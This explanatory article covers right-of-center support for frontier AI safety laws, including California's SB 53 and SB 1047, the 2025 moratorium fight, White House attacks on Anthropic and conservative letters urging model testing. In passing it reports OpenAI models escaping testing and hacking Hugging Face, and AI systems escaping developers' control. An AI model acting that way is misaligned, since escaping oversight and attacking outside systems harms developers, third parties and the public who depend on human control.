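# Right-of-center advocates for frontier AI safety regulation

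## Why do critics call AI safety a Democratic cause?

Frontier AI safety regulation means laws and proposals that place duties on the companies building the most capable AI systems, to keep those systems from causing a disaster. In the United States, the states have moved first. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a right-of-center think tank, covers laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois. Democrats govern all three states. Opponents in and around Donald Trump's White House describe AI safety itself as a project of the left.

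Some Republicans also support AI safety, which weakens the critics' claim. In October 2025, Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed a statement against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intellect. The signers wanted a ban until the public strongly supports the work and scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely. A CNBC report republished by Newsio (2025) lists the two men alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

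Two signatures prove little, but the question matters in practice. Democrats won the midterm elections of November 2026, and *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) predicts that voters will judge them in 2028 on what they have done about AI. Trump will still be president for those two years. Without a two-thirds majority in both chambers, Democrats need his signature to pass a federal law, and he is unlikely to sign a bill that his party regards as a Democratic cause.

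### Four terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Lawmakers usually identify these models by the computing power or money used to train them. California's threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations, and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is above it. Catastrophic risk is the chance of mass death or very large damage through AI, for example when a model gives someone expert help in making a biological weapon.

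Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. The best-known attempt in AI policy is the moratorium, a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the Senate removed from a budget bill in July 2025. "Right of center" covers Republican officeholders and strategists, writers at conservative institutions or outlets, and public figures who back Republican candidates. The term is broad enough to include both Bannon and a business-minded Republican senator, who have little in common.

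### What a frontier-risk rule requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the usual model for frontier AI safety regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the nation's first frontier AI safety law and a milder successor to SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed the year before.

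The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its heaviest duties on frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) from theft. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models that it uses only in-house.

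All frontier developers, including smaller ones, must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they warn the authorities.

SB 53 requires each company to write and follow its own framework, rather than adopt a common list of safeguards. An analysis for the California Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach", and the law's definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It must also come from one of a few named causes, such as a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control.

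That bar turned out to be high. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the episode. OpenAI had opposed the law, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

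Lawmakers agree least on outside audits. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, foreign and voluntary schemes by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds near-universal support for safety frameworks, risk assessment and safeguards, but not for audits. California's legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote, so developers now only have to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators. New York also dropped its audit requirement after fierce opposition, while Illinois kept one in SB 315.

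The partisan record of SB 53 supports the critics. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists two sponsors, both Democrats, and a final Senate vote of 29 to 8. California's next attempt also had Democratic backing. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the state's Democratic attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state senator introduced a bill in December 2026 to slow AI development. However, a Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047.

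### The attack on Anthropic

The current form of the charge that AI safety is a partisan cause came from a dispute over a short essay. In October 2025, Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in the essay that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency (an informal title for an adviser who coordinates policy), replied on X on October 14. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Pietsch (2025) reported the post the same day in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

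Regulatory capture means that a company shapes regulation to its own advantage, here by promoting rules that a rich firm can afford to follow and a startup can't. This accusation is about commercial motives, and it could apply to a Republican company as easily as a Democratic one. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, doubted the accusation. He judged that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sincerely believe what they say about the danger, and that the two camps disagree about the nature of the technology.

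Within a week Sacks had made the accusation partisan. He wrote that the "real issue" was Anthropic's agenda "to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states". He also accused the company of working with Scott Wiener, the Democratic state senator who wrote SB 53, to "impose the Left's vision of AI regulation" (quoted in Market Briefs). Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, joined in, arguing that the AI safety lobby and effective altruism had traditionally allied themselves with the left and were angry at losing influence (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and some of its donors are large funders of AI safety work. Krishnan added that safety groups were trying to "sneak in" laws for the whole country through California.

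### Ideas, people and money

Three separate claims run together in these posts, and they need separate answers.

One argument critics make is that AI safety ideas are left-wing, and it has some historical basis. CSIS traces the computing threshold in most state bills to an executive order Joe Biden issued in 2023. Krishnan's point about California also has some factual basis, because Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, likewise expects the state's choices in carrying out SB 53 to affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

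But the Trump administration has since taken up part of the same agenda. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for constant vigilance against misuse and unforeseen risks. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the director of Trump's National Economic Council, then spoke of an order that would let companies release such models only once they were "proven safe". The order that followed in June was voluntary, but CSIS notes that a federal testing center has agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, in addition to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The administration has thus accepted that frontier models can be dangerous, though it still opposes mandatory duties and states' efforts to impose them.

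Some critics claim that Democratic officials go into AI safety when they leave office. Sacks made this claim on March 1, 2026, two days after Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology in a dispute over its military use. He reposted a 2024 interview in which the investor Marc Andreessen said Biden's officials wanted to confine AI to two or three large companies under government control. Sacks wrote that the Biden staff responsible had gone to work for Anthropic as soon as the administration ended, as the conservative advocacy site MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) noted that Amodei had publicly supported Kamala Harris for president. This is reasonable evidence about Anthropic but much weaker evidence about the whole field, and it can't explain why a Republican legislator who has never worked for Anthropic or Biden would support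 AI safety regulation.

Third, critics say that Democratic donors fund AI safety. Sacks wrote of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" in November 2025. Fortune (2025) described research by the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who attributes more than $1 billion in spending on existential risk from AI to a small circle of effective altruist donors, above all the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have given overwhelmingly to Democrats. *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by the conservative Bull Moose Project, puts the wider donor class's political giving above $611 million, 99.8 percent of it to Democrats.

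The billion and the $611 million measure different things. Weiss-Blatt counted money for work on AI risk, whereas the Bull Moose Project counted political donations, which may have had nothing to do with AI. Open Philanthropy, the Moskovitz-backed funder now called Coefficient Giving, rejected the suggestion that it spreads science-fiction gloom, but that does not address the complaint about its donors' party. CSIS, which has no stake in the dispute, also observes that some of the civil society groups active on both the state bills and the European rules had the same philanthropic funders. The claim about money is therefore the best documented of the three, but the evidence does not show that the money decides what Republicans in the field think.

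### Anthropic's reply

Clark found the attack "perplexing", according to eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation*. He said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, and he asked whether Sacks had ever published a plan for the federal regulation Sacks said he preferred.

Amodei (2025) gave a fuller answer on October 21, 2025, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that managing AI's effects on society should be a matter of "policy over politics". He listed a $200 million defense agreement, his praise for Trump's AI Action Plan, and an advisory council that includes former senior Trump officials. He said Anthropic had hired both Republicans and Democrats, as every major AI company does. He responded to the charge of hurting startups by saying that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million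 and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He also noted that the Senate had rejected the moratorium 99 to 1.

The point about startups is good, since the most expensive duties in SB 53 fall only on very large firms. The hiring record is less persuasive. It shows that Anthropic wants good relations with both parties, as any company with federal contracts would, and some critics say the safety movement hires Republicans as cover. The 99–1 vote is even weaker as evidence of concern about catastrophe, because a senator could vote against the moratorium to defend state powers or save a children's safety law without having any view on biological weapons.

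Anthropic's most prominent defender, LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman, may have hurt its case. Hoffman, whose firm Greylock has invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys". Sacks replied that Hoffman was the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump, so critics could cite Hoffman's support as further evidence for their claim about money.

Sacks has kept making his argument since leaving the post of AI czar. He announced in March 2026 that he had used up his time as a special government employee, a status that allows 130 days of work a year, and would become co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, Bose reported for Reuters. By August, Fortune (2026) called him the "former Trump AI czar" and no fan of Anthropic. In September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) still described him as a top Trump adviser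 on AI and quoted his view that fear of the technology was "becoming a panic". That same week, he suggested that someone had "orchestrated" a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, according to Hallas's *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026).

### What would count against the charge

None of these claims settles whether the risks are real, because a Democratic donor can pay for an accurate warning. They are claims about who wants frontier-risk rules and why. Evidence about Republicans can therefore count against them, and four kinds of it matter most:

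- A Republican held the view independently, before any tie to a safety group or from premises that Democrats don't share.
- A Republican proposed binding rules, with duties and penalties for developers. Bannon's and Beck's signatures do not reach this mark.
- Republicans voted for such rules when a roll call put their names on record.
- A Republican paid a price for it, such as a lost donor, a hostile campaign or the anger of the White House.

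If conservatives independently reach the same worry about AI through religion, national security or distrust of large technology companies, that mainly weakens the claim that the ideas belong to the left, regardless of who first wrote them into law. Republican bills and votes weaken the claim that Democrats are the people behind the cause. Republican legislators answer to Republican voters, and a bill with a Republican sponsor is hard to attribute to former Biden staff at one company in San Francisco.

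Donor influence is harder to rule out. A donor can pay for a report, a fellowship or a television advertisement, and a Republican who accepts the work may still be sincere. Losing standing in the party suggests sincerity, since people seldom accept that loss for a view they hold only on someone else's behalf, but it isn't conclusive if a safety donor makes up for the loss. Republicans who took up the subject only after a grant arrived, and then never sponsored or voted for any legislation on it, would largely fit Sacks's description.

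A single person's record can also be mixed. Musk backed SB 1047, a stricter bill than the one that annoyed the White House. But Nolan reported that when Sacks and Hoffman argued over Anthropic in October 2025, Musk posted a one-word endorsement of Sacks.

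## How does concern about catastrophe differ from concern about jobs and children?

Conservatives who want the government to restrain AI companies have several reasons, which journalists often group together as AI safety. Point of View's *AI Threat to Children*, a reprint of a National Review article, describes a bipartisan "AI safety movement", but most of its evidence concerns chatbots that talk to minors about sex or suicide. Counting every Republican who objects to those chatbots as a supporter of frontier-risk rules would make the case against Sacks look much stronger than it is.

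Peyton Hornberger, who runs communications at the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that urges caution, told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that the skeptics have "two big buckets" of concerns. One is acute harms, and the other is existential threats and long-term risks. (MAGA is short for Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again" and also refers to the movement behind him.) Job losses and states' rights don't fit neatly into either bucket.

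### Four questions for sorting a proposal

These concerns are easier to tell apart by the harm a proposal addresses, whom it regulates, what triggers the duty, and what remedy it requires. A frontier-risk rule addresses mass death or very large damage, and it regulates the developers of frontier models. It applies because of what a model can do or how much computing power went into it, and it requires steps to prevent the disaster.

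A bill's sponsor is a poor guide to which concern it addresses, since Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has written bills of several kinds. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, which criticizes his bills from a libertarian position, describes his GUARD Act, which would keep AI companions away from minors, and his AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require public companies to report how many workers they fire, hire or retrain because of AI. The table compares these two bills with California's SB 53 and the usual states' rights objection to the moratorium.

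| Proposal | Harm named | Who is regulated | Trigger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act (children) | Chatbots that solicit minors sexually or coach them toward self-harm | Chatbot companies | A minor's access to an AI companion | Age checks, a ban for minors, criminal penalties |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (jobs) | Workers replaced by AI | Publicly traded companies in any industry | Staffing changes caused by AI | Quarterly reports to the Labor Department |
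| Objection to the moratorium (state rights) | States' loss of power to protect residents | Congress | A federal clause that blocks state AI laws | Removal of the clause |
| SB 53 (frontier risk) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Frontier developers, above all the largest | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Safety frameworks, incident reports, fines |

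The second question is often the most useful. A startup that rents another company's model and sells a companion app to teenagers would fall under the GUARD Act but not SB 53. A laboratory that kept its strongest model in-house, and never sold anything to a child, would still have to send California regular summaries of the risks.

A politician can act on more than one of these concerns. Newsom signed SB 53 and a chatbot law, SB 243, within a few weeks in 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, reports in its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* that SB 243 requires safeguards against suicide and reminders to minors to take breaks. The four questions are a way to sort proposals and statements, and the same person can make statements of every kind.

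### How the moratorium got into the budget bill

Advocates often cite the 2025 defeat of a moratorium on state and local AI laws as proof that Republicans care about AI safety. House Republicans had put the moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill, that year's tax and spending package. It would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". That wording appears in the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*, which counted about 1,000 AI bills enacted or pending in states and localities. The moratorium's supporters wanted one national framework instead of many state and local laws.

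IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that before the vote the drafters narrowed the ban to AI systems "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties. On May 22, the House passed the whole bill by 215 votes to 214. One Republican switching sides over the ban could have defeated the bill, but few members had noticed the clause.

Republicans were using reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority, but the Senate's Byrd Rule keeps most non-budget policy out of such bills. Ted Cruz of Texas, the chair of the Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal funding. His June 5 version offered $500 million for AI infrastructure, through a federal broadband program, only to states that paused their AI rules, Roll Call (2025) reported.

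Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording put the program's full $42 billion at risk. MultiState's *Which Laws Would the AI Moratorium Block (If It Survives)?* pointed out that states might give up a share of $500 million to keep their laws, but that a share of $42 billion would be a far bigger sacrifice. On June 21, the Senate parliamentarian, who rules on procedure, found that Cruz's provision complied with the Byrd Rule, according to CFO Dive.

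The clause had powerful supporters on the right. Andreessen lobbied for it, as did Palmer Luckey, who founded the defense company Anduril, and Joe Lonsdale, a cofounder of the data company Palantir, according to Accounting Today's *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill*. Trump wanted the package on his desk by July 4, so Republicans who objected to the clause were delaying his main bill. They were also opposing some of his richest supporters.

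### What the Republican objectors said

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, did more than anyone else in her party to get the AI moratorium removed. Nashville's music industry is in her state, and she feared the moratorium would block the Elvis Act, a Tennessee law against using AI to mimic musicians' voices without consent. She also wanted Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law before it stopped states from acting. She warned in her office's *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) that the moratorium could let large technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives".

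Hawley's two reasons were federalism and jobs, not catastrophe. He told The Western Journal that "as a matter of federalism" states should be able to try different regimes. When The Hill asked about the clause, he said he was for AI only "if it's good for the people", and cited its possible effect on the job market. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin told The Hill that he was "not a real fan of the federal government" and that Congress should let the states experiment.

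Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, organized 16 other governors, including Brian Kemp of Georgia, Kim Reynolds of Iowa and Spencer Cox of Utah, to join her on June 27 in asking Congress to remove the clause. The Republican governors (2025) praised the rest of the bill and endorsed Trump's goal of "American AI dominance". They defended Arkansas laws on copyright, people's likenesses and sexually explicit AI images, and a Utah law requiring that people be told when they are dealing with an AI. They complained that Congress was "burying" a loss of state power without a public debate. They did not mention biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure or loss of control over AI.

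State legislators made similar arguments. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and a former school counselor, told Woolf that she first thought of a law her legislature had just passed to protect children. She said she favored light regulation, but "we don't beta-test on our kids". Cochrane (2025) named both of his main concerns in the title of his Fox News opinion article, *Federal AI power grab could end state protections for kids and workers*.

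The national populists were angrier about who would benefit. They belong to the part of Trump's coalition that distrusts large technology companies and puts workers, families and national identity first. Bannon told the Wall Street Journal, in remarks Woolf quotes, that Congress couldn't let "these tech bros not have any regulations for a decade".

Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, is the only one of them who is hard to classify. She had voted for the bill in the House, and on June 3 she admitted she hadn't known about the clause. Her post, which Washington Examiner (2025) reproduced, was mostly about state power. She called the clause "a violation of state rights" and promised to vote against the final bill if it stayed in. But she also wrote that "we have no idea what AI will be capable of" in ten years, and that even experts warned of this.

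That second argument is closer to the frontier concern than anything the governors wrote, because it is about what future models might do. But Greene named no particular disaster, and she asked for the clause to be deleted, not for any duties on developers. She belongs in the state-rights row of the table, although her reasoning could have led her to a stronger position.

### The failed compromise and the 99–1 vote

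Cruz tried to win over Blackburn with a deal they announced on June 29. IAPP reported that it would have cut the pause from ten years to five and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses. The deal kept the link to broadband money.

The deal lasted about a day. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a bipartisan group that wants AI safeguards, objected that even an exempted law would survive only if it put no "disproportionate burden" on AI, so many child-safety laws, and the Elvis Act itself, could still fall under the ban. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* includes the objection. Bannon and others also called Blackburn's office in outrage, according to Woolf. Late on June 30, Blackburn called the text "unacceptable" because it protected children less well than the Kids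 Online Safety Act would, News From The States reported.

Blackburn then joined Cantwell, the Democrat Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins in an amendment to strike the clause. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 early on July 1, during 27 hours of continuous voting. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. Trump signed the package without the moratorium on July 4.

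The 99-1 vote overstates Senate opposition to the clause, since Cruz himself voted to strike it once he saw that it was lost. According to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*, he blamed China, Newsom, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups that wanted to "mandate woke AI", but left out the Republican governors. Sacks used nearly the same language against Anthropic that October. Cruz's explanation was incomplete, because the person who broke the deal was a conservative from Tennessee with her own reasons.

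Those reasons also limit what supporters of frontier-risk rules can conclude from the vote. In public, the Republican objectors talked almost entirely about children, artists, jobs and state power. No state yet had a frontier-risk law for them to save, since SB 53 came three months later. The vote is good evidence that Republicans would resist preemption when it threatened laws they liked.

### Populists who name catastrophe

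Some people on the populist right do talk about the most powerful systems. Joe Allen, who appears on Bannon's *War Room* podcast, wrote a book against transhumanism, the project of using technology to go beyond human limits. He told Woolf that building the most powerful systems was "among the most blasphemous endeavors that one could embark upon". He objected to making an image of the human mind and then something greater, "a de facto God".

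Allen has the same target as the safety movement but a different complaint. An engineer who fears losing control of a superhuman machine would be satisfied by proof that it was safe. Allen presumably wouldn't be, because he would still see a perfectly obedient machine as a false god. A safety framework of the kind SB 53 requires would not resolve his objection. He also told Woolf that people should be wary of handing "their children's minds to tech oligarchs", so even he mixes the two kinds of concern. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, thinks the religious objection is the central one on the right. He told Woolf that it was about "man's place in the cosmos".

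Bannon's signature on the October 2025 statement is harder to classify because the statement cites several kinds of danger. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* precedes its call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" with a list of dangers: economic obsolescence, lost freedom and dignity, national security risks and "even potential human extinction". The statement had 71,390 signatures at the latest count. According to the blogger thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the organizers put Bannon and Beck in the first group of names on the page, with the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

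The statement at least partly answers three of the four questions. The harms include catastrophe, the ban would apply to anyone building superintelligence, and the remedy is stricter than anything in SB 53. The weak point is the trigger. The organizers describe superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and no regulator could tell from that description when a company had to stop. The statement expresses a frontier concern but doesn't propose a workable rule, since it names no agency, test or penalty.

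A signature also doesn't show why someone signed. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt signed too, and in a comment that CBS News published he asked whether AI needed to "groom our kids, turn us all into slop junkies" and make money from advertising. Bannon and Beck did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to The Star's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025). Reuters read their support as a sign of possible growing unease about AI on the populist right, and the evidence supports little more than that.

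### The letter of May 2026

The clearest case came seven months later, in mid-May 2026, when Humans First, a conservative group led by the Tea Party activist Amy Kremer, sent Trump a letter with more than 60 signatures. The signers wrote that the most powerful AI systems could already, or would soon, "assist in designing bioweapons, breaking into critical infrastructure, or manipulating financial markets". They wanted the government to treat such systems as seriously as it treats nuclear materials and aircraft. They asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier AI systems" before deployment, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026).

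Besides Kremer and Bannon, the signers included Steinhauser and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also lists Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a socially conservative think tank, Ryan Girdusky of the 1776 Project PAC, and the psychologist Geoffrey Miller. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* reported that around three dozen signers were church leaders. Steinhauser and Van Beek work for AI safety groups, so their signatures are weak evidence of what conservatives at large think, and those of Bannon, Girdusky and the church leaders are better evidence.

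This letter belongs in the frontier row because it names the right kind of harm, concerns frontier developers, and proposes a duty that begins before a model's release. It also goes further than SB 53, under which a company writes its own safety framework and can launch a product without permission. The signers rejected that approach, writing that "we cannot trust these companies to police themselves", according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026).

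The proposal still has gaps. The signers asked Trump for an executive order but left him to decide which models were "potentially dangerous" and who would test them. A check before release would also have come too late to stop the OpenAI models that escaped during testing and hacked Hugging Face.

The letter also mentions threats to children, workers and the American "way of life". Kremer's account of how she came to the subject is almost entirely about children. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), she said she became involved because of stories about chatbots that manipulated children, or that helped adults commit crimes or take their own lives. She described her agenda as family-first. Her history suggests that concern about child safety can lead a person to call for a licensing system.

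Bannon's path was similar. He had warned his audience about job losses for more than a year before the letter, which he told Axios "takes us next level" because it demanded mandatory testing and government approval. In July 2025 he wanted states to keep their powers, but by May 2026 he wanted the federal government to decide whether a company could release a model, even though he had once promised to dismantle the administrative state. The White House did not support requiring federal approval, and Axios reported that even the officials who supported testing had backed away from the idea.

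### Hawley and the working man

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order asking the leading AI companies to voluntarily let the government review new models 30 days before release. A few hours later, Hawley addressed about 500 people at a black-tie gala in Washington, according to The Dispatch. American Compass, a populist think tank with close ties to Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, hosted the gala, and several administration officials attended.

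Senator Josh Hawley's speech, quoted in his office's *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala* (2026), was as dark as anything the safety movement has produced, but the threat he described was to labor, the family and the moral covenant on which he believes the country rests. He said that AI, left to itself, would "gather power into the fewest hands the world has ever seen". He told Republicans to choose between being "the party of the boardroom" and the party of "the worker and the family and the small town". He named no dangerous capability and proposed no duty for the developers of frontier models.

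A week later, Hawley (2026) explained what he meant by safety in *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*. He wrote that the "most dangerous frontier" of AI was "your child's bedroom", not the boardroom or the battlefield. He told the story of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents allege that ChatGPT coached him before he killed himself, and noted that the Senate Judiciary Committee had approved the GUARD Act 22 to 0. His other two subjects were jobs and data centers.

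Senator Josh Hawley has made such remarks repeatedly. In September 2025 he gave a speech about AI's threat to workers, described in his office's *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (2025). Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026) reported that in January 2026 he was betting that children's safety, job fears and rising costs would turn his party against the technology companies. Two weeks after the gala he attacked AI companies again in a closed-door speech to the Teamsters union, according to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026).

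But Hawley has also sponsored the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require frontier developers to submit their models to the Energy Department before deployment. Unlike the speech, the bill addresses frontier safety. He may think working people are easier to rouse over jobs and children than over a risk they can't picture, or he may simply care more about jobs and children; his speeches fit either explanation.

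### Do mixed motives weaken the frontier case?

People who worry mainly about catastrophe have good reason to be nervous about allies whose main concern is children. A coalition built on that concern can break up once its opponents exempt child-safety laws from limits on state AI regulation. The Cruz–Blackburn deal nearly had this effect. It exempted laws on child safety and likeness but would not have protected a law like SB 53. Blackburn accepted the deal for a day before deciding that its protection for children was too weak.

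Trump used the same approach in a December 11, 2025 order that tied some broadband money to whether a state's AI laws conflicted with his AI Action Plan. Reason notes that the order exempted state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and government procurement. It did not exempt laws on the development of frontier models. The White House had made concessions on the subjects that mattered most to Republican governors and parents, but it was still pressing states over their other AI laws.

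The allies also disagree about what to do. In September 2026 Bannon appeared with Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, at an event in Washington. Sanders wanted a treaty with China to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem" away from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to domestic rules (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). They agreed about the "oligarchs" who run the AI companies. A month later Humans First published an "America First AI Policy" that included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Export controls can slow a rival's work on frontier models, but visa restrictions seem to belong more to the immigration debate. The Inquirer (2026) observed that the safety movement's new populist allies "don't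 necessarily share" its most extreme fears.

However, the moratorium failed. Had it passed in its original form, California could not have enforced SB 53. Parents, country musicians and governors who had never thought about rogue AI preserved the state's ability to regulate, and legislators who did care about catastrophe used it within three months. Most successful coalitions include people who want the same vote for different reasons, and for a frontier-risk bill, getting enough votes matters more than why people support it.

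Some of these allies also seem to have changed their minds, or at least broadened their concerns. Toscano is the best example. In the autumn of 2025 he told National Review that "the main thing" was AI that posed as a friend, a therapist or a priest, which he called an attack on human beings and their social nature. He signed the Humans First letter in May 2026. That September his institute joined a coalition letter, published by ARI (2026), that warned Senate leaders of "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity".

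That letter followed a summer of incidents in which AI systems escaped their developers' control. The signers asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits, a requirement that California and New York had dropped. Although a family-policy group endorsed the letter, it mentioned child-safety rules for chatbots only as one of several further measures that deserved attention.

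The Institute for Family Studies came to the issue through its concern with family life and human nature, and Toscano had already signed a letter, along with many Trump supporters, asking for something at least as strict. This weighs against the criticism that the institute had joined somebody else's cause, which a critic could make because many of the other signers, such as Public Citizen and Demand Progress Action, are progressive groups. The September signers also told the Senate not to give up strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards, a trade like the one Blackburn had come within a day of making.

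## Why did Elon Musk back California's SB 1047?

Elon Musk endorsed binding rules on frontier AI risk almost two years before Humans First wrote to Trump. On August 26, 2024, Musk, who runs Tesla and founded xAI, posted that California "should probably pass the SB 1047 AI safety bill". He called it "a tough call" that would upset some people, and claimed to have advocated AI regulation for over 20 years. Hetzner (2024) reproduced the post in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*.

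Six weeks earlier, Musk had endorsed Trump for president. The Republican platform that summer promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, while the state senator who wrote SB 1047 described his bill as building on that order. Musk was backing both a state bill that would have imposed stricter rules on frontier models and a candidate who wanted to remove the federal ones.

### What the bill would have required

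The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A further-trained version of such a model counted separately if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

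Starting before training, a developer had to secure its model against theft and misuse and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and every copy or modified version under the developer's control. The limit to copies under the developer's control mattered for companies that publish their models' weights, because they could not switch off copies that other people had downloaded. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had warned in July that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI".

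The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for dangerous capabilities and when it would shut a model down. The protocol had to be detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer would publish a redacted copy, and the attorney general could ask for the full one.

SB 1047 defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill covered other harms of similar severity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

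SB 1047's strictest clause, which has no equivalent in SB 53, would have barred developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. They would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, including any in which a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI models might have met that definition.

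Employees and contractors could warn the attorney general or the labor commissioner about an unreasonable risk, even if their employer had broken no law. The company could not stop them or retaliate. It also had to run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who used it.

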